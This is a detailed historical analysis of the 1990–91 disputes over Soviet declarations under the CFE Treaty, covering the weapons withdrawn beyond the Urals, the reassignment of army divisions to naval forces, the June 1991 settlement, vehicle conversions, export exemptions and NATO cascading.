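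In mid-1988, American estimates of Soviet weapons in the area roughly matched the Soviet Union's own figures. Soviet forces had changed little for years, so analysts had gradually built up a picture of them. Kerr told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the analysts had also kept up with the withdrawals in 1989. In early 1990, however, equipment began to leave faster and in greater quantities. "We essentially lost our place," he said. The analysts could no longer identify all the units the equipment came from.

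His account suggests that the pace may have been less steady than the Soviet figures make it seem. The Soviet Union gave no total for any date between July 1988 and August 1990, so a slow start in 1989 and a rush in early 1990 would produce the same average as a steady pace.

Satellites could not supply the missing information. They can photograph tanks parked in the open, but much of the equipment came from covered storage, and a shed looks the same from above whether it is full or empty. When a unit disbands, analysts also lose the known group of weapons they had been following. They could see equipment turn up at an eastern depot but could not tell where it had come from or when it had left.

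The CFE Treaty's design made it harder to show that the Soviet declaration was false. A single remaining missile could prove a violation of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because that treaty abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. But the CFE Treaty let the Soviet Union keep thousands of tanks in the area it covered, so finding one in Ukraine did not prove a violation. The United States needed a nearly complete count for the day of signature.

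Even good intelligence was difficult to use in a dispute. If the United States accused the Soviet Union in the Joint Consultative Group, its allies would want to see the evidence, and showing them satellite pictures could reveal the capabilities of American satellites. The allies could not easily check for themselves. Images from France's SPOT satellite, for example, were not sharp enough for definitive measurements.

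Senator Richard Lugar asked whether this failure cast doubt on America's ability to monitor the treaty. Kerr replied that it would be much easier to detect Soviet forces preparing for war than to follow a hurried withdrawal. His answer is reasonable as to military danger, but it does not help establish how many weapons the Soviet Union had in the area on 19 November 1990.

### What Moscow had probably counted

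The CIA's best explanation was that the Soviet Union had declared the weapons it expected to have in the area when the treaty entered into force, or perhaps somewhat before then. Ronald Lehman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also thought the Soviet figures were a projection.

This explanation fits the known errors well. The army had written off weapons before destroying them, and other weapons reached the east later than planned. It also explains why those errors made Soviet holdings look smaller, since a withdrawing army will have fewer weapons later than it has now, and a forecast will therefore be lower than a current count.

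Deliberate understatement would have had the same effect, however. Kerr told Gertz that either deception by the Soviet military or poor accounting could explain the discrepancy. The Soviet Union left the undeclared aircraft where satellites could see them, which is evidence against an elaborate deception. The February corrections are more suspicious. By then, Soviet officials could have found out which trains had left late and which weapons were still awaiting destruction in November, but they added only 683 ground weapons, fewer than the 800 that American analysts were sure about.

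Whatever the motive for giving a forecast, the treaty required a count of the weapons held on the day of signature. But the Soviet Union could gain from omitting a weapon only if it later moved the weapon out of the area or destroyed it outside the treaty's procedures. An undeclared tank that stayed in Europe would still count against the ceiling in 1995, and inspectors might find it. In July 1991 the American government told the Senate that nearly all the disputed equipment seemed to have gone.

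### Fewer inspections, more weapons at each site

The fall in the number of objects of verification had cut the opening round of inspections from an expected 320 to about 180, but the American government thought inspectors would see more weapons on each visit.

A rough calculation supports this. Early in October, Soviet officials had expected to have about 76,000 ground weapons at 1,600 objects of verification, an average of 48 at each. They declared 63,870 at 895, an average of 71. If inspectors chose objects at random, they would have seen about 15,200 ground weapons in 320 visits under the October figures, and about 12,800 in 180 visits under the declared ones. Each is about a fifth of the corresponding total, because the quota was a fifth of the objects.

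The smaller number was also enough to uncover large violations. Experts whose calculations the Senate committee cited estimated that 11 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation that affected 20 per cent of declared holdings. This is close to what a simple model predicts if one site in five has too many weapons and inspectors choose sites at random:

1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91

Small violations were harder to detect. If only one site in a hundred had too many weapons, then under the same model 320 inspections would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one such site, but 180 inspections would have only an 84 per cent chance.

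NATO might not get all 180 inspections either. The treaty allowed each state to inspect other members of its own group up to five times a year, and these visits counted against the inspected country's quota. If the Soviet Union's five former allies each made all five inspections, NATO could lose 25.

Putting more weapons in one place helped inspectors only if they could see them all. On a shared base, the host set the boundaries between units and so decided which parts a team could enter. The committee worried that on a very large base the Soviet army could move weapons between units while inspectors were still crossing it. It still thought there were enough inspections, although an inspection quota based on the number of weapons would have been harder to manipulate.

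### The Senate's condition

The senators also had to decide what should happen if the Soviet Union had declared too few weapons. Most American officials thought the treaty based reductions on the holdings each state declared, so a state could benefit from a false declaration unless the others persuaded it to correct the figures. Helms argued that the Soviet declaration was not part of the treaty and that American intelligence should determine the true number. The United States would then have been relying on an estimate of missing weapons that had fallen from as many as 40,000 to no more than 3,000 in about two months.

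The U.S. Senate's *Senate Debate on the Resolution of Ratification* includes a proposed amendment that would have kept the United States out of the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet Union was neither violating it nor probably violating it. The Foreign Relations Committee had recommended a milder condition, which required the American government to keep seeking clarification of what the Soviet Union had held on the day of signature. If the president determined that any state had held more than it declared, the United States would have to seek additional reductions.

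The condition recorded the committee's view that the Soviet Union should not benefit from incorrect figures, but it did not oblige the Soviet Union to destroy anything more. The president first had to decide that the declaration was too low, although the committee doubted that anyone could ever confirm the largest claim. The United States would then have had to persuade the Soviet government to accept further cuts. Inspections could do little to help, because inspectors arriving in July 1992 could count the weapons at a site that day but not those that had left since November 1990.

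## Reassigning army weapons to naval, coastal and rocket forces

Besides sending weapons out of Europe, beyond the Urals, the Soviet Union kept several thousand others inside the treaty's area and reassigned them on paper to other forces. The data books that Soviet delegates handed out in Vienna in November 1990 showed that the High Command had placed three motor rifle divisions, the army's standard mechanised infantry formations, under the navy. They also listed a new naval branch, the coastal defence forces, with more than 800 tanks. The Soviet government claimed that none of this equipment counted towards its ceilings, and it made the same claim for armoured vehicles in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran its land-based nuclear missiles.

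Reassignment, which diplomats called "resubordination", meant placing weapons under another service or agency without moving them out of the area. It caused a more serious dispute than the missing weapons did. The two sides largely agreed on how many weapons there were but disagreed about what the treaty covered, so better intelligence could not have settled the dispute. It blocked American ratification for months.

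### The weapons in dispute

After the Soviet Union corrected its data in February 1991, 5,457 ground weapons were still in dispute. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, breaks them down by military force.

| Force | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
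| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All four | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

(The committee printed 3,462 as the total for armoured combat vehicles. Its entries add up to 3,444, and only that number fits the overall total.)

This was less than a tenth of what had gone beyond the Urals, but it was a lot compared with what the Soviet Union still had to destroy. Based on its declared holdings, it had to give up only 763 artillery pieces. If the 1,080 pieces in its naval and coastal forces also counted, that number rose to 1,843. For tanks, the number rose from 7,575 to 8,508.

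The sources disagree about where the three divisions went. An American history of the treaty's inspections, also available from FAS, places them in the naval infantry, the Soviet marines. This is unlikely, because the naval infantry had 120 tanks in the area, at most an average of 40 for each division, and a Soviet motor rifle division normally had around 200 or more. The coastal defence forces had 813, or 271 for each division, so most or all of the three divisions probably went there. Some of the naval infantry's weapons may never have belonged to the army, since the marines were an old force and the negotiators had already discussed how to inspect them.

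Figures for the first Soviet omission also differ. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the American government's official commentary on the eventual settlement, gives a figure of more than 6,000 weapons, including equipment held by DOSAAF, a state organisation that gave civilians military training, and tanks and artillery held by internal security forces. In February the Soviet Union accepted that these two groups of weapons counted, which reduced the number in dispute to 5,457.

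FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* gives a more exact figure of 6,289, without a breakdown. This is 832 more than the February total. The Soviet Union added only 683 ground weapons to its declaration that month, so that concession probably explains most of the difference, but not all of it unless the larger figure also includes aircraft or helicopters.

The inspection history gives the rocket forces 1,791 vehicles in one chapter and 1,701 a few pages later. The Soviet government's statement of June 1991 has 1,701, and the total of 5,457 adds up only with that number. The higher figure may be a misprint or come from the uncorrected November data, but none of the sources explains the difference.

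### The Soviet argument and the reply

For the naval and coastal forces, the Soviet argument ran as follows:

1. The mandate for the CFE talks excluded naval forces.
2. The naval infantry and the coastal defence forces belonged to the navy.
3. Tanks and guns assigned to them were therefore naval equipment, even though they were on land.
4. The treaty's ceilings and inspections did not apply to naval equipment.

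The premise about the mandate was correct. A State Department official acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* that the treaty left out naval forces because the United States had demanded it.

For the rocket forces, Soviet diplomats argued instead that the vehicles did internal security work, which the treaty exempted. They never explained why they had left out the 18 civil defence vehicles, which were PT-76 light amphibious tanks.

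The treaty gave the naval argument some support because Article III's list of exemptions was incomplete. The list mentioned neither land-based naval aircraft nor heavy bombers, yet the treaty's ceilings covered neither. Even the Senate committee thought that the treatment of naval aircraft contradicted the treaty's plain wording. A Soviet lawyer could argue that if the navy's aircraft could stay outside the ceilings without a listed exemption, its tanks could too.

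The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's five remaining allies, rejected the argument. They relied first on the text of Article III, which did not exempt navies.

They also relied on the negotiating record, including the history of the naval aircraft. In written answers to senators, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the American negotiator James Woolsey said that drafts of Article III had covered these aircraft until the last days of the talks. When it became clear that the Soviet Union would never accept this, the negotiators moved the aircraft to a separate declaration but left Article III unchanged to keep the counting rule broad. If the treaty had already excluded everything in the navy, the negotiators would not have needed to take the aircraft out.

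The negotiating history also suggests that the treaty covered naval infantry. Negotiators agreed that inspectors could visit these units only through challenge inspections, which a host may refuse. They would have had no reason to agree on how to inspect a force that the treaty did not cover.

The 21 states had a much stronger case than the Soviet Union. A mandate sets the subject of a negotiation, but the text that the parties sign determines their obligations. Even if the mandate had protected the existing navy, a state could not necessarily have extended that protection to army divisions by moving them into its navy. All the negotiators had agreed to leave out naval aircraft and heavy bombers, but only the Soviet Union thought they had also agreed to leave out tanks.

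### If each state could define its own armed forces

James Baker, the American secretary of state, told the senators that the Soviet reading would have made the treaty's limits "virtually meaningless". A state could have avoided them by assigning equipment to any organisation it chose not to count as part of its "conventional armed forces".

The Soviet tank figures show how far this could have gone. The Soviet Union had 20,725 tanks in the area at signature, on its corrected figures, and a maximum of 13,150. Suppose that it had placed the other 7,575 under the coastal defence forces the week before. Its counted holdings would then have been exactly 13,150, and its reduction liability would have been

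13,150 − 13,150 = 0 tanks.

All 20,725 tanks would have remained in Europe. The Soviet Union could later have bought more tanks for its coastal forces without exceeding any ceiling, and the other 21 states could have done the same with forces of their own.

Reassignment was in this respect worse than moving weapons to Siberia. A state that sends a tank across the Urals has to pay for the train and can't use the tank in Europe until it brings it back. Reassigning the tank takes little more than an order, lets its crew stay in the same barracks, and makes the tank harder to inspect.

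The Soviet Union's actual claim was more modest, but it would still have broken the rule limiting any one country's share. Adding the disputed weapons to its permitted maximum would have let it keep 14,083 tanks and 14,255 artillery pieces, above the single-state limits of 13,300 and 13,700.

### From deadlock to agreement

In early December 1990 Woolsey flew to Moscow with a small team to see the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Dmitriy Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev. The inspection history's chapter on the delay to ratification, hosted by FAS, describes an angry meeting. Yazov refused to consider any change and said the weapons might belong in a future treaty on naval forces but not in this one. Woolsey told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". Further meetings in Houston and Brussels achieved nothing.

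On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union handed in its corrected data, which still left out the 5,457 weapons. Baker announced the same day that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. The following week the State Department warned that the dispute could also stop new talks in Vienna on troop numbers. American officials thought this threat would put pressure on the Soviet Union, because it had promised to withdraw nearly all its troops from Eastern Europe and presumably wanted a legal limit on other countries' troops on the continent.

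The other signatories held back too. Czechoslovakia's parliament approved the treaty, but President Václav Havel did not intend to sign the ratification until the dispute was over. The British Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg rejected the Soviet claim about the navy's weapons in his written answer of March 1991, recorded in Hansard.

Western officials were unsure why the Soviet Union had reassigned the weapons. The Los Angeles Times found that people at the Pentagon mostly put it down to "plain old chiseling" by a military that was regaining influence in Moscow. Officials elsewhere in the government thought the General Staff wanted to force navies onto the agenda of the next negotiation, which fits what Yazov told Woolsey, and to keep as many weapons in Europe as it could now that the Soviet Union had lost the protection of its Warsaw Pact allies. Some observers suspected that the High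 Command wanted to wreck the treaty. Baker saw signs that Soviet officers and civilians disagreed, but would not speculate about decisions inside the Soviet government.

The Soviet offers during the winter look more like an attempt to keep the weapons than to wreck the treaty, although the civilians may have been behind the offers. In February the Soviet Union promised not to repeat the manoeuvre if the three divisions could stay in the navy. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* reported that in March it offered to count half of the disputed weapons. One American official took this as a sign that Moscow wanted a solution, but the United States and its allies turned it down because they wanted the Soviet Union to renounce its reading of the treaty. By accepting, they would have left more than 2,700 weapons outside the ceilings and conceded that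 a state could take weapons out of the count by reassigning them, with only the number open to negotiation.

When the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, asked Baker in Moscow that month to reconsider, Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." By then the dispute was also holding up a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and the next summit between Bush and Gorbachev, so the Soviet leadership risked losing far more than a few thousand weapons were worth. Bush wrote to Gorbachev, and Baker appealed to Bessmertnykh again in late April, but neither had much success.

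In May Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with new proposals. Stanislav Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, later wrote that Gorbachev had ordered the general not to come home without a solution. On 21 May, after two days of talks, Moiseyev spent about 15 minutes with Bush in the Oval Office. Bush restated the Western position, according to *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* (Popadiuk, 1991).

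Moiseyev proposed that the naval and coastal forces should keep their weapons, and that the Soviet Union should count them towards its ceilings. The rocket forces would also keep their vehicles, up to a fixed number, but these would not count towards the ceilings. Inspectors could visit the naval and coastal units only through challenge inspections. He set out the Soviet position in a letter to Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary at the State Department. On 1 June, Baker and Bessmertnykh reached agreement in principle in Lisbon.

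The two governments had settled a dispute among 22 states largely between themselves. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained about this, since the Americans had not always kept their allies informed. The settlement still needed the consent of all the signatories, who met for the purpose in Vienna on 14 June. (The inspection history places this conference in The Hague on 18 June. The Soviet statement itself bears the heading "Vienna, 14 June 1991", and the treaty documents that Overheid.nl (1992), the Dutch government's website, publishes give the same date for the commitment.)

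### The statement of 14 June 1991

The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) has seven short sections. It was legally binding, unlike the political pledge the Soviet Union made the same day about its weapons beyond the Urals.

The Soviet Union promised that its coastal defence forces, naval infantry and rocket forces would hold no more weapons in the area than they had on the day it signed the treaty. The table above shows these limits.

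**Ceilings.** From 40 months after the treaty's entry into force, the weapons of the naval and coastal forces had to fit within the ordinary Soviet maximum. If those forces kept all 933 of their tanks, everyone else whose tanks counted could have

13,150 − 933 = 12,217 tanks.

If the marines gave up 100 tanks, the army could keep 100 more. The same was true for artillery and armoured vehicles, and under the treaty's lower limits for particular regions.

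**Compensating reductions.** The Soviet Union had left the naval and coastal weapons out of its holdings at signature, so its reduction liability was too low by the same number. It therefore agreed to reduce its holdings in the treaty area by a further 3,738 weapons.

| Category | Destroy or convert inside the area | Withdraw, and destroy or convert the same number outside | Modify so that they no longer count | Total |
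|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 467 | 466 | 0 | 933 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 486 | 486 | 753 | 1,725 |
| Artillery | 540 | 540 | 0 | 1,080 |
| All three | 1,493 | 1,492 | 753 | 3,738 |

The statement required the Soviet Union to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the area. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators replied that destroying half a tank was "absurd" and agreed to 467. The 753 vehicles in the third column were MT-LB armoured personnel carriers. Soviet workshops could remove them from the count by replacing the seats along one side with ammunition racks.

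The Soviet Union could destroy different weapons from the ones it withdrew. For example, it could take 466 good tanks out of Europe and scrap 466 worn-out ones already in Siberia. It had to announce beforehand where it would destroy weapons and how many, and provide "sufficient visible evidence", which the two governments took to mean evidence that satellites, or aircraft under a future agreement on overflights, could see. According to FAS's commentary, the two governments expressly agreed that there would be no right to on-site inspection.

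Under the treaty's exemption for internal security organisations, the Soviet Union could keep 1,701 armoured personnel carriers in the rocket forces without counting them towards its limits. In return, it agreed not to give these forces any other kind of weapon limited by the treaty. The vehicles guarded missile bases, which the Americans also wanted well guarded because they worried about what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became less stable.

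**Inspections.** The naval and coastal forces did not become objects of verification, so inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections. But the Soviet Union promised "effective verification" and agreed to report these forces' weapons in the same detail as the army's. Its negotiators reserved the right to refuse an inspection in exceptional cases involving national security, but accepted that systematic refusals would break the promise.

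Section VI was the most important part of the statement for the future because it set a general rule. All weapons in the limited categories based on land in the area would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or the declaration on naval aircraft made an exception. The 18 civil defence vehicles therefore counted, since no exception covered them. The rule also prevented the Soviet Union from arguing that weapons were exempt because they were assigned to a newly created force.

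The settlement therefore dealt with all 5,457 weapons. The Soviet Union had to make up for 3,738 of them with reductions elsewhere, 1,701 were exempt, and 18 counted like any other weapon.

The drafters deliberately avoided deciding who had been right. They wrote of equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which identifies the type of weapon without conceding that the treaty limits that equipment. The Soviet Union assumed its obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", but in the language of legal duty, using "shall" where the political declarations had used "will". FAS's *CFE Statements* reproduces the replies in which the United States and the other 20 signatories accepted the statement as "a satisfactory basis for proceeding toward ratification". The exchange became a separate agreement that would take effect with the treaty and last as long. It did not oblige anyone to ratify,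 but Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

### What each side conceded

The Soviet Union gave up most of the advantage it had sought. It had to count all the naval and coastal weapons toward its ceilings and reduce its holdings by the same number. It also accepted caps on these forces that the treaty had not imposed. But the treaty would have required much of this if the Soviet Union had declared the weapons from the start.

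Baker told the senators that the settlement explicitly departed from the treaty only by letting the Soviet Union withdraw 1,492 weapons from the area instead of destroying or converting them there. He thought the exemption for the rocket forces and the limits on inspections required no departure from the treaty.

The American commentary's treatment of the rocket forces is generous. The treaty exempted vehicles held by organisations "designed and structured" for internal security in peacetime, but the Strategic Rocket Forces existed to launch nuclear missiles. The commentary justified the exemption by what the vehicles did, which is a looser test than the treaty's. Guarding missile bases was a reasonable use for them, but a state could claim that many armoured vehicles were used for guarding.

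The rule on inspections was also a larger concession for the coastal defence forces than for the marines. The negotiators had agreed before signature to exempt the marines from ordinary inspections, but the regiments of the three motor rifle divisions would have been open to such inspections if the divisions had stayed in the army. The Soviet Union weakened inspections of these divisions by moving them to the navy, and the settlement let it keep this advantage.

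The Soviet Union came out somewhat ahead of where it would have been under the other 21 states' reading of the treaty. It kept 1,701 vehicles outside the count, moved 1,492 weapons that it would otherwise have had to eliminate in the area, and made several army units harder to inspect. But it had to destroy or convert another 1,492 weapons outside the area, and it damaged its credibility and delayed other agreements it wanted. The United States and its allies protected the ceilings and obtained a clearer rule for the future, but not the renunciation they had demanded in March.

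Senators Joseph Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms objected to this last point. The Soviet Union had agreed not to act on its reading of Article III, but it never withdrew that reading. It maintained that only the June statement limited its naval and coastal forces, so it regarded the rule in Section VI as a new obligation it had chosen to accept. The other 21 states believed Section VI restated what Article III had always meant.

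The three senators had proposed another approach during the dispute. The American government would send the treaty to the Senate, which would approve it on condition that the Soviet Union accepted the correct reading of Article III. The committee believed that Moscow would most likely have given in if other countries had ratified on the same terms.

The Soviet Union might have renounced its position if pressed, given how much else the dispute was delaying. But the treaty needed Soviet ratification, so a refusal would have left the other states with nothing. Demanding a public surrender might also have helped the officers who disliked the treaty. The settlement gave the other states almost all the practical benefits of a renunciation, because Section VI closed the gap for as long as the treaty lasted.

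Because the June statement was outside the treaty, breaking it would not necessarily violate the treaty, although other states could raise a breach in the Joint Consultative Group and might be entitled to withdraw. The committee therefore attached a condition to the Senate's approval, under which the United States would treat any action inconsistent with the statement as equivalent to a violation of the treaty.

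The committee was less comfortable with the exemption for internal security forces, which Section VI left intact. The treaty set no ceiling on the armoured personnel carriers or multi-purpose attack helicopters these forces could hold, and inspectors could reach them only through challenge inspections. The committee feared this would give states an incentive to hide equipment in them. Transfers in the opposite direction also posed a risk, because the break-up of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was moving some of its armoured units into the defence ministry, where their vehicles would normally count towards the treaty's limits.

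In 1995, Lunev claimed in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* that Moiseyev's American counterpart had advised him in Washington to transfer the disputed divisions to the interior ministry, where they would be exempt. Lunev wrote that the Soviet and later the Russian military followed this advice, and that by then the ministry's troops had thousands of tanks and guns outside the treaty's limits.

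No other account supports this, and the exemption never covered tanks or artillery, whichever ministry held them. The June statement left the disputed weapons with the naval and coastal forces. Lunev's own article suggests that at least one division stayed there, because he described the 126th coastal defence division, based in Crimea, as part of the Black Sea Fleet. Its weapons still counted toward the treaty limits, and in late 1995 they were one reason Ukraine, where they were based, was technically over its limits.

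## Exports, converted vehicles and tanks sent to the Gulf

Besides moving and reassigning weapons, the Soviet Union lowered its count by altering thousands of armoured vehicles so that they no longer met the treaty's definitions. Other countries lowered their counts too. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria listed weapons for export, NATO members gave surplus weapons to their allies, and the United States sent tanks from Europe to the Gulf War. The treaty allowed most of this, so these cases help distinguish what was unusual in the Soviet conduct from common practice.

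### Turning troop carriers into tractors

The MT-LB is a tracked armoured vehicle that can carry infantry or tow a gun. The Soviet Union's allies used it as a troop carrier. According to *Article XXII*, part of the US government's commentary on the treaty, the Soviet army used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit. The army also used them to carry troops in the north, because they moved well over snow and ice.

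Soviet negotiators wanted to leave the MT-LB tractor out of the treaty. NATO refused, but it accepted a Soviet proposal to convert the vehicles. Mechanics took out the infantry seats along the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. This made the tractor a "look-alike", the treaty's term for a vehicle that resembles a type limited by the treaty but does not count towards the ceilings. By the day the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had converted 8,900 of its 10,200 MT-LBs. In the June 1991 settlement, it agreed to convert 753 of the remaining 1,300.

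If the 8,900 had still counted, the Soviet reduction liability for armoured combat vehicles would have been

9,890 + 8,900 = 18,790 vehicles.

But the Soviet Union would have gained just as much by converting the troop carriers after signature. The treaty recognised conversion as a way of making reductions and allowed it until 40 months after entry into force. A vehicle converted before signature never counted towards the Soviet reduction liability, while one converted afterwards added to the liability and then met it. Either way, the army kept a tractor and had one troop carrier fewer. Sending a tank across the Urals, however, lowered the liability only if the tank left before the signing.

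The conversion was probably easy to reverse. The mechanics did not touch the engine, tracks or armour, and a workshop that can weld racks into a vehicle can presumably cut them out and put the seats back. That is far less work than rebuilding a sawn-up tank. The US government judged in its commentary that the conversion removed the MT-LB's capacity to carry troops as effectively as the changes NATO countries had made to many of their own look-alikes, but this does not show how long the change would last. It was more cautious in its commentary on the June 1991 statement, which FAS hosts, writing only that the conversion "reduces the number of troops that can be carried".

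The treaty let the Soviet Union convert vehicles away from the sites where inspectors observed reductions, so other states could not insist on watching. Satellites were little help, because the difference was inside the vehicle. But states had to report their look-alikes, and inspectors could examine them. In answers to senators, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the American government listed look-alikes as one category in which the Soviet Union might try to hide extra weapons, but thought a militarily significant number was unlikely to escape notice.

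If the Soviet Union was telling the truth about how it used the MT-LB, the conversions changed little. Its army lost seats it seldom needed, and NATO faced almost the same force as before. The remaining danger was that the army would refit the vehicles in a crisis, but it would then have needed something else to tow its anti-tank guns.

The treaty named each version of a carrier that was exempt as a look-alike. Every other version of a listed carrier counted, even if it could no longer carry troops, so a state could not call just any altered vehicle a look-alike. For example, the BTR-40 CP was the only exempt variant of the Soviet BTR-40 carrier.

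Senators also asked about vehicles that might be designed to fall just outside the definitions, such as an armoured vehicle with no room for infantry and a 74-millimetre gun, one millimetre too small for a tank. The American government replied that such a vehicle could still count under the general definition of an armoured combat vehicle if the Joint Consultative Group agreed. The negotiators had deliberately left out some armed vehicles because of their purpose. The Soviet 2S6 and the American Vulcan anti-aircraft gun, for example, did not count because they were mainly meant to shoot at aircraft.

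### Weapons awaiting export

The treaty exempted weapons awaiting export if they were in the area only temporarily and the state was following its normal practices. Czechoslovakia put some 5,560 weapons in this class, equal to about half of everything it had declared in the five categories at signature. Bulgaria put 1,326 in the class, equal to 18 per cent of what it had declared.

Both countries greatly enlarged their export plans after the signing, when they corrected their data at the end of the 90-day period. Exports were more flexible than transfers across the Urals because a country could reclassify a tank without moving it. If a tank counted in November was relisted in February as awaiting export, the country's reduction liability fell by one. The correction was legitimate only if the tank had been awaiting export on 19 November.

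The United States and other signatories doubted, with good reason, that Czechoslovakia normally exported on this scale. The country's only known firm contract was with Syria, for about 300 T-72 tanks, or roughly 5 per cent of the list. Without buyers for the rest, it was hard to argue that the weapons were in the area only temporarily. The United States also objected to the Syrian sale itself because it opposed selling arms to states that supported terrorism.

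Czechoslovakia answered that it needed the money and would rather sell the weapons than destroy them. The Americans sympathised but said Czechoslovakia still had to meet its treaty obligations. They and several other governments privately tried to persuade it to revise its figures, hoping to avoid a formal complaint in the Joint Consultative Group.

The treaty capped the number of retired weapons a state could exempt, but it set no limit on exemptions for exports. Czechoslovakia's export list was more than twenty times as long as the cap on retired weapons would have allowed. Because no such cap applied to exports, the other states had to argue about what was normal.

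The exemption for weapons still in manufacture depended on the same test. A senator asked whether the Soviet Union could store tank hulls in one place and turrets in another and claim that neither was a tank. The American government replied that stockpiling abnormal numbers of partly assembled weapons would violate the counting rule. This reading is sensible, but a state with a large arms industry could defend a high number as normal for its factories.

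The private talks had not succeeded by late 1991, when Czechoslovakia still planned to export about 5,560 items. The country split in two at the end of 1992, less than two months after the treaty formally entered into force. It is unclear how many of the weapons Czechoslovakia or its successor states sold under the exemption.

Czechoslovakia listed slightly more weapons than the 5,457 that the Soviet Union tried to exempt as belonging to its naval, coastal, rocket and civil defence forces. Yet Western governments held up ratification over the Soviet claim and dealt with the Czechoslovak one quietly. Czechoslovakia was no threat to NATO, and the weapons it sold would at least leave Europe. It was also stretching an exemption that the treaty contained, while the Soviet Union was claiming one for its navy that the other signatories said did not exist. Still, if the other states had accepted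 either claim, thousands of weapons would have escaped destruction.

### Passing weapons to allies

NATO members with too many modern weapons gave some of them to allies with older ones, a practice they called cascading. The recipient then had to destroy older weapons to stay within its own maximum. Suppose country A has 1,000 tanks and a maximum of 600, while its ally B has 500 old tanks and a maximum of 500. A could give B 400 tanks, and B would then have to destroy 400 of its old ones.

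| | A destroys | B destroys | Total destroyed | Tanks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1,100 |
| A gives B 400 tanks | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1,100 |

The transfer shifts A's liability to B. The alliance still destroys 400 tanks, but they are B's old ones instead of A's newer ones.

This holds only if B is already at its maximum. If B had started with 400 tanks, it could have kept 100 of the new ones, and the two countries would have destroyed 300 tanks instead of 400. Some NATO members were below their maximums, so transfers to them reduced the total the alliance had to destroy, although they could not take the alliance over its ceiling.

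The United States planned to give away 1,993 tanks, 636 armoured combat vehicles and 339 artillery pieces, mostly to Turkey, Greece, Spain and Portugal. According to the Senate report on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States would not have to destroy anything if it completed the transfers within 16 months of the treaty's entry into force. It still chose to scrap about 640 old M-47 tanks, and contractors in Buccino, Italy, destroyed 632 of them. The US Code's *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members* allowed the government to give the weapons to its allies free of charge. Germany, the Netherlands and Italy also passed on equipment, and by August 1994 the programme covered 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces.

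The scheme worked as arms control only if the recipients scrapped their old weapons. According to British and American defence experts cited by The Independent, Greece and Turkey were apparently failing to do so. Turkey started with 3,928 tanks and received another 1,057, an increase of nearly 27 per cent. BASIC, a research group, warned in a report that NATO might be helping the war in Yugoslavia spread to neighbouring countries.

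A temporary increase did not in itself break the treaty. The American government had told senators that a state could exceed its maximum, and even its holdings at signature, during the 40-month reduction period if it reported its weapons and met each deadline for destroying its share. The experts' claim is therefore evidence that Greece and Turkey were slow to scrap their old tanks, but not that they violated the treaty.

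(The published figures for Turkey conflict. Hansard (1993) records a British minister telling Parliament in October 1993 that Turkey had received 837 tanks, well below The Independent's figure. She also gave a total of 550 armoured combat vehicles. In Hansard (1995), her answer of January 1995 puts the number of armoured vehicles at only 200, although a running total should not fall.)

Cascading let NATO countries keep their better weapons, just as the Soviet Union did by moving modern equipment to its eastern units. The alliance also had much less to destroy in the first place: apart from East Germany's equipment, only about 2,000 ground weapons. The important difference from the Soviet transfers is that a tank the United States gave to Turkey normally stayed in the treaty's area, where it counted towards a ceiling and inspectors could visit it. (Part of Turkey was outside the area, and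 a tank there would not have counted.)

### American tanks in the Gulf

The closest Western parallel to the Soviet transfers came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Before the treaty was ready to sign, the United States took 836 tanks from its stocks in Europe, and none of them would return. It gave 220 M60A3s to its allies in the Persian Gulf and sent the other 616, which were more modern M1A1s, to its own forces there.

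Under the treaty's formula, these tanks would not have counted toward NATO's reduction liability, just as 16,400 Soviet tanks no longer counted toward the Soviet Union's. But the American government committed to treating all 836 as if they had still been in Europe on 19 November 1990. (The published answer to the senators gives the year as 1991, a misprint.) The tanks could stay in the Gulf, but NATO would still have to destroy as many tanks as if these had never left.

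The United States also sent armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters from Europe to the Gulf. It planned to bring back the aircraft and much of the army's equipment. Weapons that returned before the treaty entered into force needed no special promise, because the formula used the higher of the two counts and the second count would include them.

The American promise had the same effect on these tanks as an earlier reference date would have had. The Soviet Union had not offered to count any of its 57,300 weapons beyond the Urals this way, and counting them would have raised its liability for ground weapons about fourfold.

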